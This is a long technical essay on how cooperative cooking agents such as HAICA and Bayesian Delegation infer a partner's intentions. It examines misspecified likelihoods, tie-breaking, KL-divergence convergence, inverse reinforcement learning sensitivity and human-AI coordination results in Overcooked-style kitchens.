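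The success rates don't show a large difference in efficiency, though. If failed episodes count as 100 steps, as seems likely, HAICA took about 56 steps when it succeeded and Bayesian Delegation about 31. Even the version with two short simulations took only about 43. That version needed 1.3 seconds per step, some 60 times longer than HAICA, but a robot might manage with that if its partner isn't in a hurry.

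The results also depended on the order. HAICA always did worse when the agents had to make two separate salads. With the best SP values, it did better on the mixed salad in two of the three kitchens, where Bayesian Delegation struggled most.

Many of HAICA's wasted steps came from how its agents choose actions. If one agent holds the only chopped lettuce and the other holds the only plate, one of them has to put its item down. HAICA's agents don't consider that the partner may be about to do the same thing, so both put their items down, pick one up and start again. An agent could fall into this loop even if it knew exactly what its partner intended. Pöppel and colleagues had to add a penalty for picking up an item just after putting it down.

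### Choosing the best settings afterwards

Resonance appears to have helped much more with salad, where it raised the success rate from 0.76 to 0.89, than with soup. But Pöppel and colleagues chose the SP values separately for each of the nine scenarios, based on success rate, and appear to report results from the same runs they used to choose them.

Suppose SP made no difference in some scenario and every pair of values had a true success rate of 0.76. If each of 66 pairs were tested over 20 episodes, the best would still be expected to succeed in about 19. Luck has less effect in scenarios where nearly every pair succeeds or fails, but selecting the best pair in each scenario could still explain most or all of an overall rise to 0.89.

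The chosen values do little to reduce this suspicion. For two separate salads, the best pairs were 0.8 and 1.0 in one kitchen, 0.2 and 1.0 in another, and 0.3 and 0.4 in the third. Pöppel and colleagues say SP seemed to have little effect on success with the single tomato salad or the two salads. They suggest there is little uncertainty about the goal when the agents have only one order to complete, and that an agent often can't adopt its partner's intention because the partner has already taken the only item. Choosing the values on one set of episodes and testing them on another would have settled the question, and at 1.3 seconds per episode it would have taken little time.

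### Partners that are copies of the observer

In all these experiments, HAICA agents cooked with other HAICA agents. Since both use the same route search, an observer that assumes the right intention should predict its partner's next step nearly every time, so an α of 0.9 is, if anything, too low.

This also hides the problem with equally good first moves, because a copy presumably breaks ties in the same way as the observer.

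*Mind or Message?* (2026) shows how much more accurate an observer can look when its partner matches it. In the experiment, an agent reads a transcript and reports what the other party values most. The researchers kept the transcript the same and changed only the reader's own private table of points. Readers named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when their own table matched the partner's, and 51.6% when it was the opposite, so they were partly reporting their own preferences. HAICA assumes that its partner walks the way it does, not that its partner shares its preferences, but testing an agent with copies of itself favours both kinds of projection.

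### What the Bayesian Delegation experiments add

None of HAICA's experiments changes the likelihood alone. HAICA and Bayesian Delegation differ in how they choose their own actions, what counts as an intention, where the prior comes from and how they use the result. When Pöppel and colleagues reduced the planning in Bayesian Delegation, they made its prior, its likelihood and its own moves worse at once, so the drop in success from 0.92 to 0.53 doesn't show that a rough likelihood is harmful.

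The original experiments by Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating the value of watching a partner's actions. They compared the full method with four simpler agents, all using the same planner. One updated from a uniform prior, and another kept the informed prior without updating it. A third never considered working on the same sub-task as its partner, and the fourth, called "greedy", chose whatever it could finish soonest, ignoring everyone else. The table shows the average number of steps over the nine scenarios.

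| Agent | Two of the same type | Three of the same type | Paired with other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Uniform prior, updated | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Informed prior, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

For pairs, the agent with no action likelihood, which therefore learned nothing from its partner's actions, was only 2.3 steps slower than the full method, a difference of about one standard error. Its prior still changes with the state of the kitchen, and this seems to be nearly enough. If an agent can do this well without an action likelihood, HAICA's success on the same tasks is weak evidence that its likelihood is good.

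Updating did help in some cases. With three agents, it saved almost seven steps. With two agents, it reduced moves that undid the previous one from 2.6 to 1.0 per episode. It was especially useful for the mixed salad in the kitchen with a full divider, where the lettuce, tomato and plate can be combined in three orders and neither agent can do the whole job alone. Agents that don't update can agree on an order only by luck, and they often get stuck with each holding something the other needs. These are the cases where a better or worse likelihood might change the outcome.

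Wang and colleagues also paired different types of agents that had no previous experience of each other. Full Bayesian Delegation was the best partner on average, by a small margin. With the three partner types that both it and the non-updating agent met, it averaged 2.4 fewer steps than the non-updating agent. Most of this difference came from the greedy partner, with which the full method took 58.9 steps and the non-updating agent 63.3. Observation plausibly helps more when a partner ignores the sensible division of work that the prior expects. However, all the agents planned their movements in the same way, so the pairings test how well agents cope with unfamiliar choices of sub-task more than with unfamiliar ways of moving.

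Their last experiment examined the inferred beliefs directly. Forty-five people watched six scenes of two agents cooking and used sliders to rate how likely each division of work was. Each person made 51 judgments as the scenes unfolded. Full Bayesian Delegation matched the average judgments better than any of the four simpler agents did. In one scene, an agent carries a chopped tomato to the counter, perhaps to plate it next or perhaps to free its hands for the lettuce. The method's expectation differed from people's at first, but the two agreed after a few more steps.

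Wu et al. (2021) add in the journal version that the method was sometimes much more confident than people in one division of work, although people also found that division the most likely. They chose the rationality parameter to maximise the correlation with these same judgments, which gives the method a small advantage. The experiment also measures agreement with people, who didn't know the agents' real intentions either. Still, it tests inference separately from cooking skill, which none of the HAICA experiments does. Running the fixed-probability likelihood on the same six scenes would be an easy way to compare the two methods.

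### An experiment that would isolate the likelihood

A better test would begin with recordings, so that the observer's mistakes can't affect what the actor does. A HAICA agent always acts on its most probable intention, so the program can record the true intention at every step. For actors that don't store an intention, the labels can come from the game, as they did for Ni and colleagues.

Several observers would then watch the same recordings. They would share the list of intentions, the checks, the prior and the rule for carrying beliefs forward, and differ only in the likelihood:

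- the fixed-probability version with α at 0.9
- the same version with α divided among equally good first steps
- a softmax based on walking distances
- a softmax based on the values from Bayesian Delegation's planner
- a version with α at one sixth, which makes all six actions equally likely under every intention

The last of these versions removes only the evidence from actions. If it does as well as the others, the checks account for all of their performance. The designer should set the parameters of the other versions on separate recordings. The designer should also replace the flattening with the switching rule, because with twelve intentions the limit of 0.40 would hide most differences in confidence.

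The obvious score is how often the most probable intention is the true one. The average logarithm of the probability given to the true intention is also useful, because it penalises confident mistakes. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot infers which of 30 recipes a person is cooking. The study also records when the robot first guesses correctly and when it last guesses wrongly, and the gap between these times shows how long the robot wavers. If the true intentions are unknown, a designer can at least score predictions of the partner's next action. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does this by comparing the partner's current position with the one the agent expects next.

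Many steps give the observer no information about the person's intention, because the predicted action is the same for every plausible intention. The robot study measures how much the predicted actions for different goals differ in each situation, and its robot tries to steer the person towards situations where they differ a lot. The same measure could identify the steps worth scoring separately. Suppose the predictions differ on only 40% of steps, and that two observers are right 90% and 70% of the time on those steps but 50% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy would be 66% and 58%, so a 20-point gap on the steps where predictions differ would shrink to 8 points overall.

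The recordings should include actors that are copies of the observer, actors that break ties differently, and actors that use another planner. If the simple version did as well as the softmax on the copies but worse on the other actors, its success would be due to the similarity assumption.

The next step would be to put each likelihood back into a cooking agent. Pöppel and colleagues suggest giving HAICA the planner from Bayesian Delegation and also using the planner's values for the likelihood, which they expect would improve HAICA's actions. Because that would change both how the agent chooses actions and how it computes the likelihood, a cleaner design would test four versions, combining each way of choosing actions with each likelihood. Another option is to replace only the softmax in Bayesian Delegation, giving 0.9 to the planner's best action for each sub-task and 0.025 to each of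 the other four. This wouldn't make the agent noticeably faster, but it would show what the graded values contribute.

Carroll and colleagues ran an earlier experiment that changed only the model of the partner. They paired a planner with a simulated cook that imitated recorded human play. The planner did well with an exact model of that cook. With a model learned from different recordings, it could do much worse than a planner that assumed an optimal partner, because the agents got stuck. Those models predict actions without inferring intentions, but the result shows that the quality of a partner model can greatly affect performance in this kind of kitchen.

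The comparison should also include an agent that receives its partner's true intention from the program. If this agent cooks no better than one that ignores its partner, the task can't distinguish a good likelihood from a bad one. Soup with both agents informed might well fail this check, so soup with one uninformed agent and the mixed salad with a full divider are better tasks to start with.

Comparing cooking scores precisely also takes far more episodes than the published comparisons used. Measuring the difference between success rates of 0.89 and 0.92 with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,700 episodes per system. HAICA could run these in under 40 minutes on the computer Pöppel and colleagues used, while full Bayesian Delegation would need about six weeks. Scoring the inferences on recordings takes far fewer episodes, because each episode contains many steps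 at which an observer can be right or wrong.

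## When a wrong likelihood still finds the right intention

Without an experiment that isolates the likelihood, a designer can still work out when the simple version will succeed. No real cook takes the predicted step with a probability of exactly 0.9 and each of the other five actions with a probability of 0.02. The fixed-probability likelihood is therefore always misspecified, meaning it does not contain the process that produced the behaviour. It can still lead to the right intention, because Bayes' rule only compares the intentions with each other.

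### The condition on match rates

Let r_i be the match rate of intention i, the share of the actor's actions that equal the action predicted for i. The match-counting formula then becomes

ln [P(i) / P(j)] = ln [P₀(i) / P₀(j)] + n × (r_i − r_j) × ln [α(|A| − 1) / (1 − α)]

If i is the true intention and r_i stays above r_j by some fixed margin, the last term keeps growing and eventually outweighs any starting odds. The true intention therefore becomes the most probable in the long run if the actor's moves match the action predicted for it more often than the action predicted for any other intention. As long as α is above 1/|A|, its value affects only how fast the odds grow and how confident the observer becomes, not which intention ends up most probable.

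The right intention can still be found when the actor is quite unreliable. Suppose a cook wants an onion, and the onion and plate intentions always predict different steps. The cook takes the onion step 40% of the time, the plate step 25% of the time, and does something else otherwise. An α of 0.9 is far from the true value, but the onion intention still gains 0.15 more matches per step than the plate intention on average, which multiplies its odds over the plate intention by an average of about 1.8 per step.

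The long run can mean many steps, though. After 20 steps the onion is ahead by three matches on average, but the plate still leads about 16% of the time. Most intentions in the kitchen last only a few steps, so the match rates have to differ a lot for the condition to be of much use.

The observer will also be far too confident. If a cook who wanted a plate made the same mistakes in reverse, one match should multiply the odds by 0.4/0.25, or 1.6, instead of 45. A lead of three matches should give odds of about 4 to 1, but the observer would calculate 91,125 to 1. This overconfidence does no harm if the observer only needs to know which intention is most probable.

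A wrong likelihood can do harm when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that fetching a plate wastes 2 steps if the partner is already fetching it, and leaving the plate wastes 10 steps if the partner isn't. The observer should then leave the plate only if the probability that the partner is fetching it exceeds 10/12, or 0.83. After one match for the plate, starting from even odds, the correct probability is 0.62, so the observer should fetch the plate. With α at 0.9, the observer calculates 0.98 and leaves it.

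### The closest hypothesis wins

The match-rate condition is a special case of a general result about misspecified models, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(a) is how often the actor really takes action a, and q(a) is the probability that a model gives it, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) × ln [p(a) / q(a)]

It is zero if the model is exactly right, and it grows as the model gives lower probabilities to actions that the actor often takes. If q_i is the fixed-probability likelihood for intention i, the formula becomes

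D(p ‖ q_i) = constant − r_i × ln [α(|A| − 1) / (1 − α)]

where the constant is the same for every intention. The intention with the highest match rate is therefore the one with the smallest divergence. For the unreliable cook, the divergence is 0.82 for the onion and 1.39 for the plate, and the difference of 0.57 is the average growth in the log-odds per step. Both models are poor, and the observer becomes certain of the onion only because the plate's model is worse.

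*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, as observations accumulate, a misspecified posterior concentrates on the set of hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves this for much larger collections of hypotheses, under conditions on the prior and the collection's complexity. For independent observations and a short list of intentions, each with nonzero prior probability, the law of large numbers is enough to prove it.

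Steps along a path are not independent, because each one starts where the last one ended. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends the result to such data. Under its conditions, the probability of a hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its divergence per observation minus the smallest divergence of any hypothesis. One condition is that the average log-likelihood per observation converges over time, and a six-step walk to the onions is hardly long enough for that.

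None of these theorems guarantees that the closest hypothesis matches the agent's actual intention. If a cook who wants an onion moves more like the observer's model of someone fetching a plate, more evidence makes the observer more certain, wrongly, that the cook wants a plate.

Several hypotheses can also be equally close to the truth, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles among them. In the kitchen, a cook might wander about and take the onion step and the plate step equally often. The difference between the two intentions' match counts then drifts at random. If every step matches one of the two, one intention will be ahead by about eight matches on average after 100 steps, which gives odds of more than 10^13 to one. Chance alone determines which intention is ahead, and the lead can later reverse.

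### An efficient actor and a broken tie

The match-rate condition can fail even if the actor never wastes a step. Suppose the actor starts at square (0,0) and wants an item at (3,3). It takes three steps right and then three up, which is one of the shortest routes. The only other possible goal is an item at (6,0), directly to the right of the start. When right and up are equally good, the observer's route search always returns up.

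For the first three steps, the observer predicts up for the true goal and right for the rival. The actor moves right each time, so the rival gets three matches and the true goal gets none. From (3,0), only up leads towards the true goal, and the actor moves up for the last three steps, matching the prediction for that goal each time. The table shows the odds with α at 0.9, six actions and equal priors, first for this observer and then for one that uses the earlier remedy of sharing α among all equally good first steps.

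| Step | Action | Odds with one predicted action | Odds with α shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 45 to 1 for the rival | 2 to 1 for the rival |
| 2 | Right | 2,025 to 1 for the rival | 4 to 1 for the rival |
| 3 | Right | 91,125 to 1 for the rival | 8 to 1 for the rival |
| 4 | Up | 2,025 to 1 for the rival | 5.6 to 1 for the true goal |
| 5 | Up | 45 to 1 for the rival | 203 to 1 for the true goal |
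| 6 | Up | Even | 7,290 to 1 for the true goal |

With a single predicted action, the observer is nearly certain of the wrong goal halfway through, and even on arrival it has no preference between the goals. Watching for longer doesn't necessarily help. If the item were at (4,2) and the actor again went right first, the observer would still favor the wrong goal by 2,025 to 1 when the actor arrived.

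Splitting α equally between the two good steps gives each a probability of 0.45, so a step to the right favours the rival by only two to one. The first step up then reverses the odds, because it leads away from the rival.

The remaining lead of 8 to 1 is reasonable if the actor chooses at random whenever two steps are equally good. If it instead picked a whole shortest route at random, the odds should be 20 to 1, because only one of the 20 shortest routes to (3,3) begins with three steps to the right. If it always walked in two straight lines and chose the first direction at random, the odds should be only 2 to 1.

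These figures assume a plain running tally. The agents that Pöppel and colleagues tested would not reach 91,125 to 1, because flattening keeps the odds between any two intentions below 7.4 to 1. If the flattened belief becomes the next prior, the first step up reverses their belief too, but they would still favour the wrong goal for the first three steps, by nearly as much as flattening allows.

### How much error the inference can tolerate

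Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which specifies how much an actor values different outcomes, from the actor's behaviour. Researchers in the field have studied whether errors that look tiny to a designer, such as breaking a tie the other way, can make the inferred reward very wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no model of behaviour will ever be completely free of misspecification, so it matters whether a mostly accurate model leads to mostly accurate rewards. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived exactly how far behaviour can depart from three standard models, including the softmax, before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

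*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. In both, the observer chooses the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable under its model of the person. The model's error is the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones.

The discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who diverges from the model by no more than that limit in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. Every observed action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error is not due to unlucky data.

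The proof constructs a person who is especially likely to act within a tiny interval around each observed action, but only if the reward has one particular value. The intervals can be so narrow that they barely change the divergence. The observed actions all fall inside them, so they are strong evidence for that value, but the observer's model misses this evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, since they would have to favour one exact pressure on the pedal over almost identical ones.

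The encouraging theorem limits the expected squared error:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. D is the divergence at the true parameters, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, meaning the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere with curvature at least c.

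With plenty of data, the inferred parameters are the best-fitting ones. The true parameters fall short of a perfect fit by D, so the inferred ones can fit better by at most D. Because of the curvature, parameters at a distance d from the best-fitting ones fit worse by at least (c/2) × d². The squared distance between the true and inferred parameters is therefore at most 2D/c. If c is 2 and D is 0.1, the squared distance is at most 0.1.

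Under log-concavity, an action's likelihood cannot fall and then rise again as a reward increases. Hong and colleagues found that even a three-by-three grid can violate this condition. In their example, going up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They also derived limits on D for particular biases, such as false beliefs about what an action will do. These limits can be very loose. In their grid experiments, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the formula multiplies the error in the person's beliefs by 100,000, so the experiments are better evidence than the limits that ordinary biases do limited damage.

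In the grid, simulated people could walk past lava to a valuable goal or stop early at a less valuable square. Some underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others cared too little about later rewards. In a second task, the observer inferred the position of a landing pad from how a simulated pilot steered a spacecraft. Some pilots misjudged the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. In both tasks, the error in the inferred reward was small when the divergence was small.

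Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a network to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model mixed this network with a nearly optimal pilot, and the inferred position became more accurate as the network's share rose. The test used the network's behaviour, rather than the players', as the true behaviour, and it covered only errors that lie between those two ways of flying, so it is weak evidence about other errors a designer might make.

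The kitchen differs from these tasks in two ways that matter here. With only six actions, the construction behind the discouraging theorem doesn't work, because nobody can hide extra probability in a tiny interval. Making one action much more likely changes the divergence noticeably. Suppose again that the onion and the plate always predict different steps, with α at 0.9. For a cook who wants an onion to match the plate's predictions as often as the onion's, the divergence from the onion model must be at least

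−ln [2 × √(0.9 × 0.02) + 4 × 0.02] ≈ 1.05

At this limit, the cook takes each of the two predicted steps 39% of the time. For any cook with a smaller divergence, the observer infers in the long run that the onion is the cook's goal.

The kitchen observer also chooses from a list, so its errors don't grow gradually with the divergence. It finds the right intention when the divergence is below the limit, but above that it may find a completely different one, such as inferring that the agent wants a plate when it wants an onion. By contrast, an inferred reward that is slightly too high may hardly change what a robot does.

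The limit is lower if the predictions rarely differ. When they differ on only one step in ten, an average divergence of about 0.1 over the whole walk can be enough to make the inference fail, if all of it falls on those steps. A model can therefore predict most steps very well and still fail on the few that distinguish the intentions.

By this measure, the broken tie is a large error. Along the path to (3,3), the average divergence from the observer's model of the true goal is 2.0, almost twice the limit. Sharing α reduces it to 0.45.

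### Intentions and options that the observer gets wrong

If the true intention is missing from the list, the observer settles on whichever listed intention fits best. Suppose a cook walks five steps to a sink next to the plates, and the designer left washing up off the list. Every step fits the intention to get a plate, so the observer becomes as certain of that intention as if the cook really wanted a plate.

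A designer can add a "none of these" hypothesis that gives each of the six actions a probability of one sixth. Each match multiplies the odds of a named intention against this hypothesis by 5.4, and each miss divides them by 8.3, so the named intention needs a match rate above 56% to become the more probable of the two in the long run. The added hypothesis helps with a cook who wanders about, but not with the one at the sink, whose steps fit the plates hypothesis perfectly.

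A likelihood of zero can permanently rule out an intention that the designer included. If α is 1, one unpredicted step is enough, and the intention's KL divergence is infinite. The 0-or-1 checks can also rule one out if the observer misses something, such as the cook putting down an onion before going for a plate. If every hypothesis gives zero probability to something that happens, Shalizi's results no longer apply, and in the kitchen the posterior is undefined because Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero.

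Replacing the zero with a small number helps, but how small it can be depends on how often the observer applies the check. If a mistaken check multiplies the true intention's probability by 0.001 once, two matches that each multiply the odds by 45 make up for it. If it does so at every step, one match per step is not enough, and the probability still falls toward zero. The number would have to be above 1/45, or about 0.022, for the matches to outweigh the mistaken checks.

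The observer can also be wrong about what the actor could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

Simulated people chose the best available route across a grid with lava, and simulated robots inferred the people's preferences with a softmax likelihood. The robots assumed the wrong set of possible routes. Regret is the reward a robot lost by inferring preferences from the wrong set instead of the right one, so it is negative if the mistake helped. Each average in the table covers 24 cases.

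| Routes the robot assumed | Could the person take the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In these cases, a person with only bad routes available takes the least bad one, but it is the worst of the routes the robot considers. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long routes, when the person dislikes both.

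Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the robot's set with the person's turns a loss into an equal gain. This is why the first two rows are exact opposites, and why the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few because this makes the worst case less likely, but it isn't always safe. In another of their experiments, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That extra route led to a regret of 0.67.

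The fixed-probability likelihood is less sensitive to such mistakes in one respect. If walls leave the cook only three possible actions instead of six, a match should multiply the odds by 18 instead of 45. Under equal priors, this error changes the observer's confidence but not its ranking of the intentions. Predicting an action that the cook can't take is more serious. If the cook wants an onion to the left but someone is standing in the way, the cook may step up to go around. The observer then counts the step as a match for the tomatoes and a miss for the onions. A designer can prevent this by making the route search treat occupied squares as walls.

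### When the wrong intention leads to the right response

An observer usually infers intentions to decide how to act, so a wrong belief does no harm if the best response is the same. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) uses this idea to reduce the number of hypotheses an agent has to consider. In its simulated classroom, a bully decides whether to pick on a victim while another student looks on and may laugh. The teacher may punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class. The bully doesn't know how much the teacher cares about each of the three students. If these weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible teachers. Pynadath and Marsella also varied the bully's motives, which gave 66 types of bully.

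Merging all teachers who would behave identically left each bully with only four or five to tell apart. A teacher could follow any of 2,401 punishment policies, but only eight were worth choosing in any of the 4,356 pairs of bully and teacher.

Pöppel and Kopp also merged teachers who behaved differently if mistaking one for the other would not reduce the bully's expected utility. For example, if the onlooker will laugh whatever the teacher does, the bully doesn't need to know whether the teacher would punish the onlooker. This left two to four teachers. If the bully accepted a loss of up to 10%, seven of the 66 bully types needed only one model of the teacher, so they had nothing to infer. But 14 types still needed two models even with a tolerance of 100%, because the wrong model could leave them with negative utility. They take the study as evidence that an observer doesn't need to consider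 every possible belief another agent might have.

A designer could apply the same test in the kitchen. When a soup is ready, the observer should fetch a plate unless its partner is already fetching one. If the items at (3,3) and (6,0) in the earlier example are onions and tomatoes, favoring the wrong one at odds of 91,125 to 1 does no harm, because the observer fetches a plate either way. But if the items are onions and plates, the observer wrongly concludes that its partner is fetching a plate, so neither of them does.

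Merging intentions can also change which response looks best. Suppose the observer assigns probabilities of 0.4 to the plate, 0.3 to the onion and 0.3 to the tomato. The plate is the most probable intention, but the partner is fetching something else with probability 0.6. If wrongly fetching the plate and wrongly leaving it are equally bad, the observer should fetch it.

Intentions that are equivalent now may not stay equivalent. Once the pots are empty, it matters again whether the partner is fetching an onion or a tomato. A designer would have to repeat the comparison for each kind of situation, working out each time what both agents would do, so it makes more sense to do this when designing the observer than while the observer is cooking.

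If a wrong belief changes the observer's action, it can also change the behaviour the observer sees next. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies agents that act on a wrong model and learn from the consequences, and notes that their actions don't always settle down. An observer that wrongly expects its partner to go to the plates might stand in the way of the onions. The partner then has to walk around it, perhaps past the plates, and the observer counts those steps as further matches for the plate. This reinforcement can't happen if the mistake leaves the observer's own actions unchanged.

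## Partners who do not act as the observer would

The similarity assumption is that the actor does what the observer would do with the same intention. This was almost true in HAICA's tests, where the partner was a copy of the observer. A person or an unrelated program may have different habits, skills or knowledge, or may plan badly. Any of these differences can lower the match rate of the true intention. They harm inference most when they also raise the match rate of one particular rival intention.

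### What each difference does to the match rate

Suppose the floor of a kitchen is a loop of eight squares. The onions are three steps clockwise from the cook, and the plates are five steps clockwise or three counterclockwise. A cook who habitually walks clockwise sets off for the plates. The observer's planner predicts that a cook going for the plates will step counterclockwise first. After the cook's first clockwise step, both routes to the plates are equally short, so the planner predicts clockwise for certain only from the third step. For a cook going for the onions, it predicts all three steps correctly. With α at 0.9 and six actions, the observer favours the onions after these three steps by 45 to one or 2,025 to one, depending on how its planner breaks the tie, and does so until the cook walks past them.

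Differences in skill can simply be differences in speed. In the version of Overcooked used in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), agents can act ten times a second, but people typically act three or four times. Even if every real move matched, the true intention would have a match rate of 0.3 to 0.4, and the intention to wait would have 0.6 to 0.7. The observer would therefore infer that a busy person intends to wait. It should ignore pauses of ordinary length and count only longer ones as waiting.

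When a partner lacks knowledge that the observer has, the observer's errors all favor the same wrong goal. Suppose a cook wants a plate, and someone swaps the plates and the onions while the cook isn't looking. The cook walks five steps to where the plates used to be. An observer that plans with the true layout counts all five steps as matching the onions and none as matching the plates, which gives odds of about 180 million to one that the cook wants the onions.

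Partners often correct their planning mistakes. A cook who wants to serve a soup might walk four steps to the pot, notice that they have no plate, and turn back. If the onions lie beyond the pot, the first four steps match the onions and the next four match the plates, so a plain count of matching steps is tied again after eight. Occasional slips in random directions, which are the only errors that α describes, do less harm than any of these because they don't favour one rival goal.

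### Agents that expected people to play like them

Carroll and colleagues measured how much the similarity assumption reduces performance with human partners. They compared three agents trained by reinforcement learning to make onion soup. The first practised with itself, and the second in a population of three similar agents. The third finished its training with a model of human play, a small network that imitated recordings of pairs of people. The recordings covered about 16 games for each of five kitchens.

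Sixty people then played all five kitchens, and each person played with only one type of agent. The agent that practised with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant. This analysis leaves out 41 games in which people mostly got in the agent's way instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over the agent that practised with itself was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

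The gap was larger with simulated people than with real ones. Carroll and colleagues think real people narrowed it by learning to work around the agents' habits. In "ring", the agents trained with copies of themselves acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. In "asymmetric", they waited for soup from one pot while the person filled the other. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow.

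Carroll and colleagues also used each agent's own policy to predict what the people would do. The agents trained with copies of themselves predicted badly and were often almost certain of the wrong action. To keep the calculation from overflowing, the researchers raised the probability of the person's actual action to 0.001 whenever it was lower. With α at 0.9, the fixed-probability likelihood never goes below 0.02, so a wrong prediction from the same planner would distort the inference less.

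The human model had limits too, predicting people poorly in "forced" and in Counter Circuit, a kitchen where the best strategy is to pass onions across a counter. Carroll and colleagues suggested this is why the agent trained with it did less well there. They also considered whether the model helped only because it acts more randomly, which exposes an agent to more situations. They doubted this, but thought training a single agent on many kitchens might recover much of the lost performance without human data.

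### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

Later results support that suggestion. The agent in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trained in randomly generated kitchens, with partners that had learned separately and were at different stages of training. Seventy-three people played with it and five other agents in two kitchens, "ring" and Counter Circuit. It scored significantly higher than all five, although it had never seen either kitchen and four of the others had trained in them.

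The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate for people who scored well. A low match rate may therefore mean that the partner is a poor cook, even if the observer has the right intention in mind.

The agent also learned to represent its partner's skill. When the researchers used its internal state to classify human partners, those classified as most skilled reported the most experience with Overcooked. In one situation, the agent puts an onion in the nearest pot if its partner is well trained. With a weaker partner, it puts the onion in another pot so that at least one soup gets finished. The representation captures general skill but not what a partner intends to do next.

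In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), an agent that had practised with varied, suboptimal partners also coordinated well with 40 people, and collided with them less often per delivery than the comparison agents did. Agents that practise with partners unlike themselves can therefore cook well with strangers without any recordings of people. An observer that relies on a single route search has no such variety of partners to draw on.

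### Actors who plan badly

The softmax likelihood allows for mistakes, so it might be expected to handle human error better. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated actors whose true rewards they knew. They changed one part of the planning calculation at a time to give the actors different biases, such as being too optimistic or looking only a few steps ahead. One observer knew the actor's bias, and another assumed softmax rationality with β = 10.

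Chan and colleagues scored each observer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. On their random planning problems, with 64 possible rewards, an observer that starts with equal probabilities and learns nothing scores ln 64, or about 4.2. An observer that ends up giving the true reward a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9. An observer that wrongly assumed softmax rationality could score worse than one that learned nothing. The wrong assumption also affected the score far more than the type of bias did when the observer modelled the bias correctly.

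The short-sighted actor, for example, starts on a small grid with a modest reward nearby and a larger one farther away, beyond a hole in the ice. It looks no more than four steps ahead and doesn't see the larger reward, so it goes to the nearer one. The softmax observer assumes that the actor considered both and concludes that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the other, or more. With β at 10, an action worth one unit less than the best is only about 0.00005 times as probable, so the observer becomes very confident in this mistake.

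An actor's short-sightedness can help the observer infer what it wants, if the observer knows about it. In another example on the grid, a rational actor always takes a detour to the larger reward, so its path doesn't reveal whether the smaller one has any value. A short-sighted actor stops at the smaller reward if it has any value and otherwise walks on. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so the observer learned practically nothing. When they planned three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the observer's score improved from 1.38 to 0.69.

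In many cases, an observer that knew the type of the actor's bias but not its strength did much better than one that used the softmax. An observer that modelled short-sightedness as a preference for early rewards also did better than the softmax when the actor had a fixed planning horizon instead. These results all come from simulated actors with a single bias each, whereas people probably have several.

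Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, modeled actors who make several kinds of mistake. The actor searches a limited distance ahead, follows the partial plan it finds, then searches again. It may also confuse its goal with a similar one or carry out an action it didn't plan. In one of their mazes, an actor wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the others it needs, and gets stuck at the second.

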